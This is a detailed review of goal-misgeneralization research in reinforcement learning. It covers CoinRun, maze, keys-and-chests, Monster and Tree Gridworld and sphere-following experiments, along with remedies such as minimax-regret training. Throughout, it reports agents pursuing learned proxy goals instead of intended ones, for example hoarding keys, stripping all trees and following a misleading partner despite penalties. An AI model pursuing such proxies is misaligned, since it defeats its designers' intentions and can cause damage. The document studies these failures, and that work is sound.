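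The actor and critic learned different proxies even though the critic helped to train the actor and both use the same image-processing layers. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, which may come from the networks' different jobs. The actor only has to choose an action. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that training favours always going right because it is such a simple pattern of action. The network would output nearly the same action in every frame, apart from jumps over obstacles, and would never need to work out where the level ends. The critic has to output a number that changes over the course of a level, because success is less likely early on, when many hazards lie ahead, than at the end, when it is almost certain. To get this right, the critic needs some visible sign of how close the end is, and a tall wall is much easier to spot than a small coin.

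Nothing in training would have exposed the mismatch, because each step to the right also brought the wall closer. The wall was solid and the episode ended beside it, so the actor had no experience from which to learn to stop. This explanation fits the results, though the experiments did not test it. Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

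Langosco and colleagues point out that even a critic that had learned the true value of every situation might not prevent goal misgeneralization. The actor it trains could still learn a different goal, because the actor generalizes separately from the critic.

The permeable wall experiment is strong evidence that the wall was not the agent's destination, but weaker evidence that the agent's goal is to move right. A contextual heuristic of pressing right and jumping at obstacles would also have carried it through the wall.

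### Whether the policy registers the coin

An agent might run past a coin because its network doesn't register the coin, or because it does but this doesn't affect the agent's actions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence on this question while studying a possible remedy. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then had it play levels where the coin's position varied. It could get help from a second agent that had trained on the varied levels. A rule determined when the first agent requested help, and the second agent then chose the next action.

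In the first version of the experiment, the rule requested help when the first agent's action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues expected this to happen at a misplaced coin, the most obvious difference from training. But the agent rarely asked for help there, so a coin in the middle of the level did little to disturb its policy. Most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realizes at that point that there is no coin and that the level is not ending. A more modest reading is that standing at the wall for many steps was new to the network, since training episodes had always ended there.

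To see how well any request rule could do, Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the levels with scattered coins. At each step, a controller decided which of the two agents would act. One controller received the screen image, and the other received only the activity in the second-to-last layer of the coin-ignoring agent's policy network. The second controller could therefore respond to a coin only if that layer contained information about it.

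The controller that received the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that relied on the agent's internal activity asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second controller had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay and where a well-chosen jump could land on one. Both controllers did far better than the earlier rules, so asking at ledges was a good strategy for a system that could not tell where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

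That is a little stronger than the evidence. The controller was rewarded only for getting coins, so its failure to use information about them suggests that the information was missing from that layer or very hard to extract. But the test covered just one layer, close to the output. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature much earlier in the network, in the third of the five convolutional layers that process the image. A network could detect coins at that stage and discard the information before choosing an action, since in training the best action never depended on it. This would explain how an agent can have a coin detector and still run past the coin. However, the two groups studied different networks, so confirming the explanation would take both measurements on the same agent.

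## Cheese in the corner: how training variety changes the chance of a proxy goal

The obvious way to prevent the CoinRun failure is to move the coin during training too. Experimenters have studied how far the rewarded object has to move, and in how many levels, both in CoinRun and in mazes.

### A proxy that survives being wrong

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze generated by an algorithm. The cheese is normally placed at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Always pressing up and right would not have got it there, because the walls differ from maze to maze and the route to the corner often doubles back.

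Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, whose size ranged from 1, where the cheese is always in the corner, to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. When the region is larger than a single cell, an agent that walks to the corner and stays there sometimes misses the cheese during training, so training penalizes that behavior.

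These agents probably learned a compromise, such as going to the upper right part of the maze first and looking for cheese once there. That policy would lose almost no reward in training, because with the experimenters' discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%. But when the cheese is at the bottom left, the same policy sends the mouse the wrong way. The experiment did not separate this compromise from plain corner-seeking, but in either case a proxy can survive training without matching the intended goal perfectly, as long as it loses little reward.

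### How many coins have to move

In CoinRun, much less variety was enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Unlike in their other experiments, the agents could therefore train on the kind of level used in the test. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much less likely to run past the coin to the end, and higher shares reduced this further. The researchers also counted how often each agent died or got stuck in its training levels, to track capability failures separately.

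Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000. Not all of these penalized running to the end, because some randomly placed coins land near the end or directly in the agent's way.

At DeepMind, Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. They placed the coin at random between a chosen point and the right-hand end of the level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length. When they used only the last 20% of the level, the coin could lie 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Agents trained this way went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

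The two CoinRun results show that a proxy goal can become less likely if the coin moves freely in a few training levels, or if it moves only slightly but does so often. In the second case, what the agent learned also carried over to coin positions it had not met in training. The maze agents did not generalize as readily.

The difference may come from what the agents see. The CoinRun picture scrolls with the agent, so a coin four fifths of the way along looks much like a coin in the middle, and a detour learned near the end works anywhere. The maze picture shows where each object is on the board, so the network can rely on position. Neither group tested this explanation, and they also used different training algorithms.

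### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

The DeepMind agents drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, a thousand times as many as the original agents had. When the coin was always at the end of the level, they still learned to run to the end, because doing so worked at least as well as fetching the coin in every extra level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels *non-distinguishing*, meaning that every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. The term also covers a maze where the cheese is completely walled off, because every policy there earns nothing and is therefore optimal for the intended goal.

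The definition deliberately covers only whether training would discourage the proxy, not whether pursuing the intended goal would also satisfy the proxy. It also explains why the extra variety need not come from new layouts. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, for example, longer training episodes were enough because they brought the agent into situations that short episodes never reached.

The important quantity is therefore the share of distinguishing levels in training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call α. They call the share the agent meets after training β. When β is larger than α, they call the change a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. The original CoinRun test is an extreme case, with α at 0 and β close to 1.

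### Help from outside the training levels

Two attempts in 2024 to make up for missing variety used information from elsewhere. One was the CoinRun experiment of Trinh and colleagues, described above, in which an agent could ask a mentor to choose its next action. The agent mostly asked too late. It also depended on a mentor that had trained with coins in varied places, so someone still had to think of moving the coin.

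The other attempt, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* by Nait El Barj and Sautory, relied on a language model, rather than the designer, to review a maze agent's policy and suggest situations in which it might fail. The agent played in those situations, and the language model judged the results. These judgments were used to train a reward model, which then guided the agent's further training on the original mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory reported clear improvements, especially where the training mazes already partly distinguished the two goals.

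### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to fix the problem by changing the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. If levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one are rare, a policy can fail in all of them and still get a high average return.

Suppose there are only two mazes. In maze A the cheese is in the corner, and in maze B it is at the opposite end. Finding the cheese earns 1 point, with no discount for delay. One policy, the corner-runner, always goes to the corner, so it scores 1 in maze A and 0 in maze B. Another, the cheese-seeker, goes to the cheese in both mazes but is slightly clumsy and fails once in a hundred episodes, so it scores 0.99 in each. Their averages depend on how often maze B turns up in training:

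| Share of maze B in training (α) | Corner-runner's average | Cheese-seeker's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.990 |

At 0.1%, maximizing the average favours the corner-runner. The cheese-seeker would have to lose nearly all its clumsiness to average higher than the corner-runner, and training may well stop before then.

*Regret* measures something else, namely how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a given level. In symbols, the regret of a policy π in a level θ is

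G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. The corner-runner has a regret of 0 in maze A and 1 in maze B. The cheese-seeker's regret is 0.01 in both. The *worst-case* regret is therefore 1 for the corner-runner and 0.01 for the cheese-seeker, however rare maze B is. An objective that minimizes worst-case regret, known as *minimax regret*, favours the cheese-seeker by a wide margin.

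To train on this objective, a second program, the *adversary*, chooses the training levels that maximize the agent's regret. If the agent always ran to the corner, the adversary would choose maze B every time, and the agent would get no reward until it began to fetch the cheese there. If the agent then forgot how to reach cheese in the corner, maze A would have the higher regret, and the adversary would switch to it. The adversary only needs to detect that the agent is doing worse in a level than it could, so nobody has to tell it what the proxy goal is.

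Training on the levels with the lowest reward can fail when a level is impossible to solve. Suppose a third maze has its cheese walled in. Every policy scores 0 there, so an adversary that minimizes reward would always choose that maze, and the agent would learn nothing. The best possible return is also 0, so the maze has zero regret and an adversary that maximizes regret would not choose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the low-reward version, and it failed in this way. In most settings, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from their generator that puts the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

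### What the proofs guarantee

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one within some tolerance ε of the best. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and prove one result for average reward and another for worst-case regret.

Training for average reward may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, is no larger than the tolerance, ε. This policy is optimal for the intended goal on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best. After the shift, when distinguishing levels make up a share β, the policy may lose more than a margin C on each of them, for an average loss of more than βC. With a tolerance of 1%, for instance, training in which 0.5% of levels are distinguishing could produce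 an agent that fails in nearly every level it meets afterwards. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it will, which depends on inductive bias.

An agent that can see the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. This holds for any proxy goal and any α. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of optimal on every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

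The guarantee weakens when the agent can see only part of a level. If two levels look identical but require different moves, no policy can be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Once the agent's regret is down to this minimum, training no longer pushes it to improve in other levels where it could do better. This limitation would apply to CoinRun, where much of the level is off the screen and the original agents had no memory.

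### Finding the rare levels

A real training program has to approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three maze games to compare ordinary training with two existing ways of doing this. They trained with PPO and a network similar to that of Langosco and colleagues.

In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse moves on a 13-by-13 grid where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. It earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in the non-distinguishing levels and is usually apart from it in the distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third game, Keys and Chests, follows Barnett's proposal, so keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test. In each game, the experimenters varied α from 0.001% to 10% and added runs at 0% and 100% for comparison.

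The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, draws a fresh batch of levels for each update from a mixture with a fixed share α of distinguishing levels. The two regret-based methods choose levels differently:

- *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest. In the other rounds the agent trains on levels from the store.
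- *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes 12 small random edits to the levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the edited copies if their estimated regret is high.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. The other, which the experimenters call an oracle, calculates the true maximum from the shortest routes through the maze. Nobody can calculate the maximum this way for most real tasks, so the oracle stands in for better estimators that don't exist yet.

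The experimenters then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Some were unsolvable, so a perfect score was impossible. The fair standard is the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization stops misgeneralizing | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | all succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
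| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | succeed at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | depends heavily on the regret estimator |

Low scores on distinguishing levels could also have come from incompetence. To check, the experimenters scored the same agents on the proxy goal, which had never earned them any reward. In Cheese in the Corner, this meant a point for reaching the corner. The agents did well on the proxy where they did badly on the intended goal, and they still performed well in familiar kinds of levels. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a much better explanation than a loss of ability.

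ACCEL with the oracle did best, performing well in all three games at every α above 0, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. Over 200 million training steps, it would draw about 1.6 million new mazes if each of its 256 parallel games received a new one, so only about 16 would have the cheese away from the corner. ACCEL can make copies of such a maze with different walls, and it keeps them for as long as the agent does badly in them. Under domain randomization with α at 1%, an agent would see about 16,000 such mazes in the same number of steps, yet it still learned to go to the corner. The share of distinguishing levels in each update seems to matter more than their total over the run.

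Additional computing might explain part of the regret-based methods' advantage, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. These methods play extra games to estimate regret, and their runs took roughly twice as long. In longer runs of Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, however, it did not do as well even after 1,500 million steps as most regret-based methods had within 200 million.

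None of these percentages is a general safety threshold. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in Cheese in the Corner. The required share depends on how strongly a network's inductive bias favours the proxy, which designers usually don't know in advance. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, the experimenters made the dish easier to learn by marking its position in six separate layers of the agent's input and the cheese's in only one. When they marked the dish only once, all the methods were fairly robust even at small α, and extra layers made domain randomization much more prone to misgeneralize.

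### Where the method fails

The proof for worst-case regret holds at any α, but in practice each adversary found fewer distinguishing levels as they became rarer. With most adversaries, the agent learned the proxy once α fell below some threshold. Level replay can only replay levels it has already drawn, and the main version of ACCEL had a similar limit because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. At an α of 0, neither could find a level that exposed the proxy.

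When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at an α of 0. The adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels although the training mixture contained none. This is encouraging for the search for such levels, but the experimenters had to let edits change the cheese's position.

Poor estimates of regret cause a different failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best result. Suppose a level has three chests the agent could open, and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0 even though it is missing two thirds of the available reward, so the adversary discards the level the agent would have learned most from. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels of this game, so an agent is unlikely to get a good result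 there by chance. The poor estimates hurt ACCEL more than level replay, apparently because ACCEL's greater freedom let it follow them further.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and higher shares of distinguishing levels enlarged the area in which agents found the cheese, but even some successful agents failed when it was in particular cells. A few such cells would only slightly lower an agent's average performance over random levels.

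The experimenters also tried distinguishing levels in which the cheese was always within a square around the corner, much like the regions of Langosco and colleagues, and tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods found more of these levels and sometimes prevented the failure. This was a harder version of the region experiment because the cheese was still in the corner in most of the training mazes.

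### Variety that nobody thought of

All of these remedies face the objection that designers cannot know in advance which features will matter. Shah and colleagues point out that even in image classification, a comparatively simple task, developers often fail to include the variety that would expose a false cue. They also note that some features stay fixed throughout training because they were fixed in the world at the time. Their hypothetical example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training, so it might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings with friends in whatever way its user prefers.

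The objection is strong against varying features by hand. In CoinRun the experimenters knew that the coin's position mattered because they had chosen it for the test. Minimax regret partly overcomes the objection, since designers don't have to guess the proxy or pick out the distinguishing levels. They only have to provide a large space of possible situations for the adversary to search. The DeepMind result also suggests that designers may not have to cover the full range of a feature, as long as it varies at all, though the maze agents that kept going to the corner are a reason not to rely on this.

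But the designers still choose the space of possible levels. The adversary in Cheese in the Corner can vary the walls, the starting point and perhaps the cheese, because these define a level. It cannot make the maze larger or add a second kind of food. If an agent had learned a proxy that fails only in larger mazes, its regret would be zero in every level the adversary could build. The proof covers any shift, but only within this space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators and learned models that generate environments could make the space very wide. They accept that if every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, a different approach may be necessary, such as letting the agent ask for help.

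Shah and colleagues discuss another approach for situations nobody foresaw. A system could keep many functions that all fit the training data, and defer to a person whenever those functions would lead to different actions. But with enough functions, some will nearly always differ from the rest, so a system that acted only when they all matched might defer too often to be useful.

Minimax regret also depends on the reward being correct in the rare situations the adversary finds. That is easy to ensure in a maze, where cheese is worth one point wherever it lies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that in practice reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases. Designers who failed to foresee a situation probably didn't check the reward for it either. If that reward is wrong, an adversary that keeps sending the agent there would train it on the mistake.

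## Keys, shields, trees and a partner to follow: useful means that become goals

Some proxies help an agent earn its reward, unlike the corner of the maze and the end wall in CoinRun, which were simply where the reward happened to be. Langosco and colleagues call these useful steps *instrumental goals*. One example is picking up a key before opening a chest. The agent learns to take the step while it is useful and keeps taking it when it no longer helps. Designers can vary how useful the step is, but they can't remove the proxy altogether, because an agent that ignored keys would never open a chest.

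### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another game in the Procgen suite, to make their version of Barnett's keys-and-chests game. As in Barnett's proposal, opening a chest uses up a key, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. These detours delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Its average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. If the experimenters simply swapped the numbers of keys and chests, the agent could open as many chests in the test mazes as in training, because the scarcer object sets the limit, so the drop can't be due to a lower maximum number of chests.

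In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, some mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key can open a chest. Others have 10 keys and 3 chests, so any key after the third is useless. An agent trained only on the first kind of maze has no reason during training to stop collecting keys.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because it is *denser* than the intended goal, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. An untrained agent moves almost at random and can open a chest only after finding a key, so it picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and always earlier. The game gives no points for a key, but the critic can learn that an agent with a key is likely to earn reward soon. Its estimate of future reward then rises when the agent picks up a key, and the training algorithm reinforces the moves that led there, even before the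 agent opens a chest. The agent also needs fewer moves to reach the nearest key than to open a chest, which makes the moves that helped easier to identify. This account is based on how actor-critic training generally works, as the experimenters did not examine the critic in this game.

A proxy that agents encounter more often than the true goal can even help during training. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 paper in which Singh and others argued that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they are trained on a proxy for it. On this view, valuing keys may have been a good way to learn to open chests, and it became a fault only when keys were plentiful.

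The agent's goal was partly right, since it still opened chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A rule of gathering all the keys before opening the chests would explain much of the same behaviour, and would only slow the agent down.

Occasionally, the agent behaved in a way that fits neither description. The game displays the keys an agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An agent pursuing more keys would gain nothing by chasing those it already had, so the behaviour looks more like pursuit of anything on the screen that resembles a key. Chests were everywhere in training, so the agent probably spent its keys too quickly for many of them to appear in the corner.

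### Shields after the last monster

In Monster Gridworld, a game built by Shah and colleagues, shields can become useless partway through an episode. The board has 14 by 14 cells and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point if it collides with one while not carrying a shield. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters on the board and on apples once the monsters are gone.

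Early in an episode, a shield can be worth several apples, because a monster that catches an unprotected agent can hit it again on the next turn. In one sample episode, the agent lost 4 points in three steps before it had a shield.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps of play per run. They discarded the best and worst seed for each length and tested the other eight on 200-step episodes. The agents could see the whole board, including whether any monsters were left.

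Over the 200 steps, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes collected almost the same numbers of both throughout. Once the monsters were gone, these two groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, so they probably just walked over the shields on the way to apples.

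The experimenters changed only the length of the game. During the first 25 steps, there is almost always a monster on the board. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all of them. The agents trained on short episodes therefore caused their own distribution shift by playing well. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem because these included boards without monsters.

Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the short episodes, from preferring shields only while monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring them. Training contained information that could distinguish these goals, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in 25 steps, so there was little pressure to learn the difference.

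The agents trained on 25 steps fell in the middle of this spectrum. In Shah and colleagues' selected videos, such an agent collects some apples after the monsters have gone but never switches to them completely. This would make sense if the network had learned to value shields somewhat less when it saw fewer monsters, but had too little practice with no monsters at all. A designer who looked only for agents that ignored apples would miss this partial failure.

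In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the experiments, the experimenters recall that they planned this failure from the start but had to adjust the game several times to produce it. At first the agent escaped the monsters by running around the board, so they made the monsters faster by giving each a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. Another early agent seemed to wander without planning its route, possibly because the shields and apples were too close together for planning to be worthwhile. Monster Gridworld therefore shows that the failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would occur without such adjustments.

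### An agent that fells its own supply

An agent that continues to learn after training might be expected to correct such a mistake. Tree Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, tests this with an agent that never stops learning and a board that never resets. The board has 10 by 10 cells and starts with ten trees. Chopping down a tree earns 1 point and removes it. New trees grow in random empty cells, but more slowly when fewer trees are standing. With n trees on the board and fewer than ten standing, the probability of a new tree is

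r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

where n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. Taking this as the chance at each step gives:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24.3% | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 17.3% | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The agent can briefly chop trees faster than they grow back because it starts with ten, but in the long run it can't, so its average reward can't exceed about 0.29 points per step. Regrowth slows gradually as the number of trees falls, but nearly stops when the last one is felled. The best policy is to keep many trees on the board and to chop less when they are scarce.

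To see what the agent had learned at each stage, Shah and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on how many trees it had left itself. They took copies of the policy from different points in training and ran them for 200 steps on separate boards with a fixed number of trees, where every felled tree was replaced at once. A policy's *affinity* for trees is

(its return − a random policy's return) / (a greedy policy's return − a random policy's return),

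where the greedy policy always goes for trees. If the random policy chops 10 trees, the greedy one 60 and the agent 35, the agent's affinity is 25/50, or 0.5. An affinity near 0 means that the agent chops no more than it would by moving at random, and an affinity near 1 means that it chops as fast as it can. The measure is approximate, since trees left standing on a real board tend to be farther from the agent than trees placed at random.

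The agent learned from 256 boards at once. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most boards had ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It still had a clear affinity for trees when only one to three were left, and it soon stripped most of the boards bare. It then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually its affinity at one to three trees dropped close to zero, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer, chopped readily when there were seven or more, and usually kept between six and nine standing. Shah and colleagues plot a single run, chosen at random, and report the same pattern with other seeds.

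The agent's growing skill caused the shift. While it was clumsy, the trees grew back faster than it could fell them, so chopping more always earned more reward. Its experience was consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible, and nothing distinguished them until the agent was good enough to run out of trees. As in Monster Gridworld, the agent's goal was somewhere between the two extremes, but here even a partial leaning towards the proxy was enough to make it chop down all the trees.

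Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data and the next step as the test. On this view, a system that learns continually still faces new situations, and can do damage before it learns from them. Leike and colleagues had expected agents in such cases to have an incentive to overcome their failures. The tree-chopping agent did have that incentive, but it could recover only because the experimenters had let a few trees grow back. In a variant where r_min was 0, a bare board stayed bare and the agent never recovered.

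This agent gives the weakest evidence of a wrong goal among the four. An agent that aimed for the highest long-run reward, but had not yet learned that trees need other trees to grow back, would have behaved the same way. It would have lacked knowledge of the environment, which Langosco and colleagues associate with capabilities. Shah and colleagues list chopping at a given speed among the agent's capabilities, which implies that it only had to slow down. But knowing when to slow down was the hard part of the task, and the agent took a long time to learn it.

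The game was a fallback for a never-ending version of Monster Gridworld. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the experimenters could not find an algorithm that learned that version, and the agent usually failed even to collect shields. It began to learn only when they removed the shields and kept a single resource.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

The agent that follows a partner from one coloured sphere to the next comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). The project aimed to create an agent that could learn from others during an episode and remember what it had learned, not to study goal misgeneralization. The agent must visit the spheres repeatedly in a cyclic order that changes from episode to episode. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere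 after that, and loses 1 point for each wrong one.

Nobody tells the agent the order. A cycle counts in either direction, so with five spheres a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. DeepMind (2022) noted when announcing the work that simple trial and error brings a large penalty. Following a scripted expert bot that knows the order leads to a much smaller one. The agent received no reward for following, but its training included an extra task, predicting the bot's position, which encouraged it to pay attention to the bot. Agents trained without the bot, without this extra task or without a memory could not solve even part of the problem.

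The expert sometimes vanished partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the order. In all 1,000 trials, the agent went round the cycle in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

The agent also followed the "anti-expert" of Shah and colleagues, a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. Visiting eleven spheres behind an expert earns 11 points, while visiting eleven behind an anti-expert earns 1 point for the first and loses 10 for the rest, a total of −9. The agent scored about as well as the expert when paired with it, but far below a policy that moves at random when paired with the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues also paired the agent with a bot that moved randomly, and the agent followed that bot too.

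The agent could have detected the problem, because its observations included the reward it had just received. Ideally, it would have treated the first penalties as evidence that the partner was unreliable and begun to explore. But in training, a visible partner had always gone the right way, so the agent never had to learn when to stop following one. This result bears on Hubinger's proposed experiment to find out where an agent stores its goal. The agent kept following its partner despite observing the penalties, which suggests that training had fixed the habit in its weights.

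When Bhoopchand and colleagues had a bot demonstrate a wrong route and then disappear, the agent continued along the wrong route alone. "Copy the demonstration" therefore describes what the agent learned better than "follow the partner" does. Because the spheres never moved during an episode, the agent could have remembered either their order or a path over the ground.

Of these agents, the sphere-visiting agent came closest to pursuing only its proxy. The shield collector ate some apples and the key collector opened some chests, but the sphere-visiting agent kept following its partner despite repeated penalties. It is less clear that this agent could have done better, because it could not solve the task at all without a bot to follow. The case may therefore fail Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test, since a little tuning might not have taught the agent to find the order by itself. It could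 at least have avoided further penalties by stopping.

An earlier version of the agent, trained in a small, flat world with four spheres, learned to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to work out the order by trying spheres, after which it no longer needed the bot. This last stage disappeared when Bhoopchand and colleagues made the worlds steadily harder. Their training program tracked how much the agent's score depended on having an expert, widening the range of worlds when this dependence was high enough and narrowing it when the dependence fell too low. This kept the agent in situations where copying was the best strategy. The worlds varied in size, terrain and obstacles, and the bot varied in speed and in how often it vanished, but it never showed the agent a wrong order.

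This case counts as found because nobody designed the training to produce it. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they had not designed the behaviour, and the experimenters recall that they did not have to coax the agent into it. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already reported copying wrong routes as a limitation of their agent. The anti-expert was a deliberate test of an agent that already existed.

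Still, the proxy was less accidental than this suggests. The designers wanted an agent that copied others, so they encouraged copying with an extra training task and a series of worlds. The reward was for visiting spheres in the right order, but they also hoped the agent would follow a partner. They did not intend it to do so whatever the result. The case is good evidence that a proxy can arise in ordinary research without anyone planting it, though a single example can't show how common this is.

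Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including some that are careless or have different objectives, so that an agent learns whom to copy and when to explore on its own. Copying would then reduce the agent's reward in some training episodes, which it had not done on any of the varied terrain.

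## The yellow line: how the random seed decides which proxy is learned

In the cases so far, the proxy was a place, a direction or a useful step. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze to test whether an agent would follow the rewarded object's colour or its shape. In training, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random in each maze so that the mouse could not rely on its position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead.

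The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. This looked like a preference for colour over shape, and Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds.

Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what its designers wanted. It had earned reward only for yellow lines, which doesn't settle whether it should prefer a line of another color or a yellow object of another shape. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems. The experiment is more useful for studying why an agent generalizes one way when another fits its training equally well.

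### Lines the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the original code and found a flaw in the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which have 25 by 25 cells, this leaves each cell two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

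The agent may therefore have gone to some gems because it saw nothing else. As a rough estimate, if the line and the gem vanish independently, and the agent has no preference but goes to the visible object when there is only one, it would see only the gem in 40% of levels and only the line in 10%. It would then reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The observed 89% is well above that, so the flaw weakens the original result but probably doesn't explain all of it.

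### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the game. Its maze always has 5 by 5 cells and no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that stay visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

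They measured capability and preference separately, testing each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured capability by the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by the share of episodes in which the agent touched a particular object first. An agent that chooses each object half the time may have no preference or may be unable to navigate the level, and episode length distinguishes the two.

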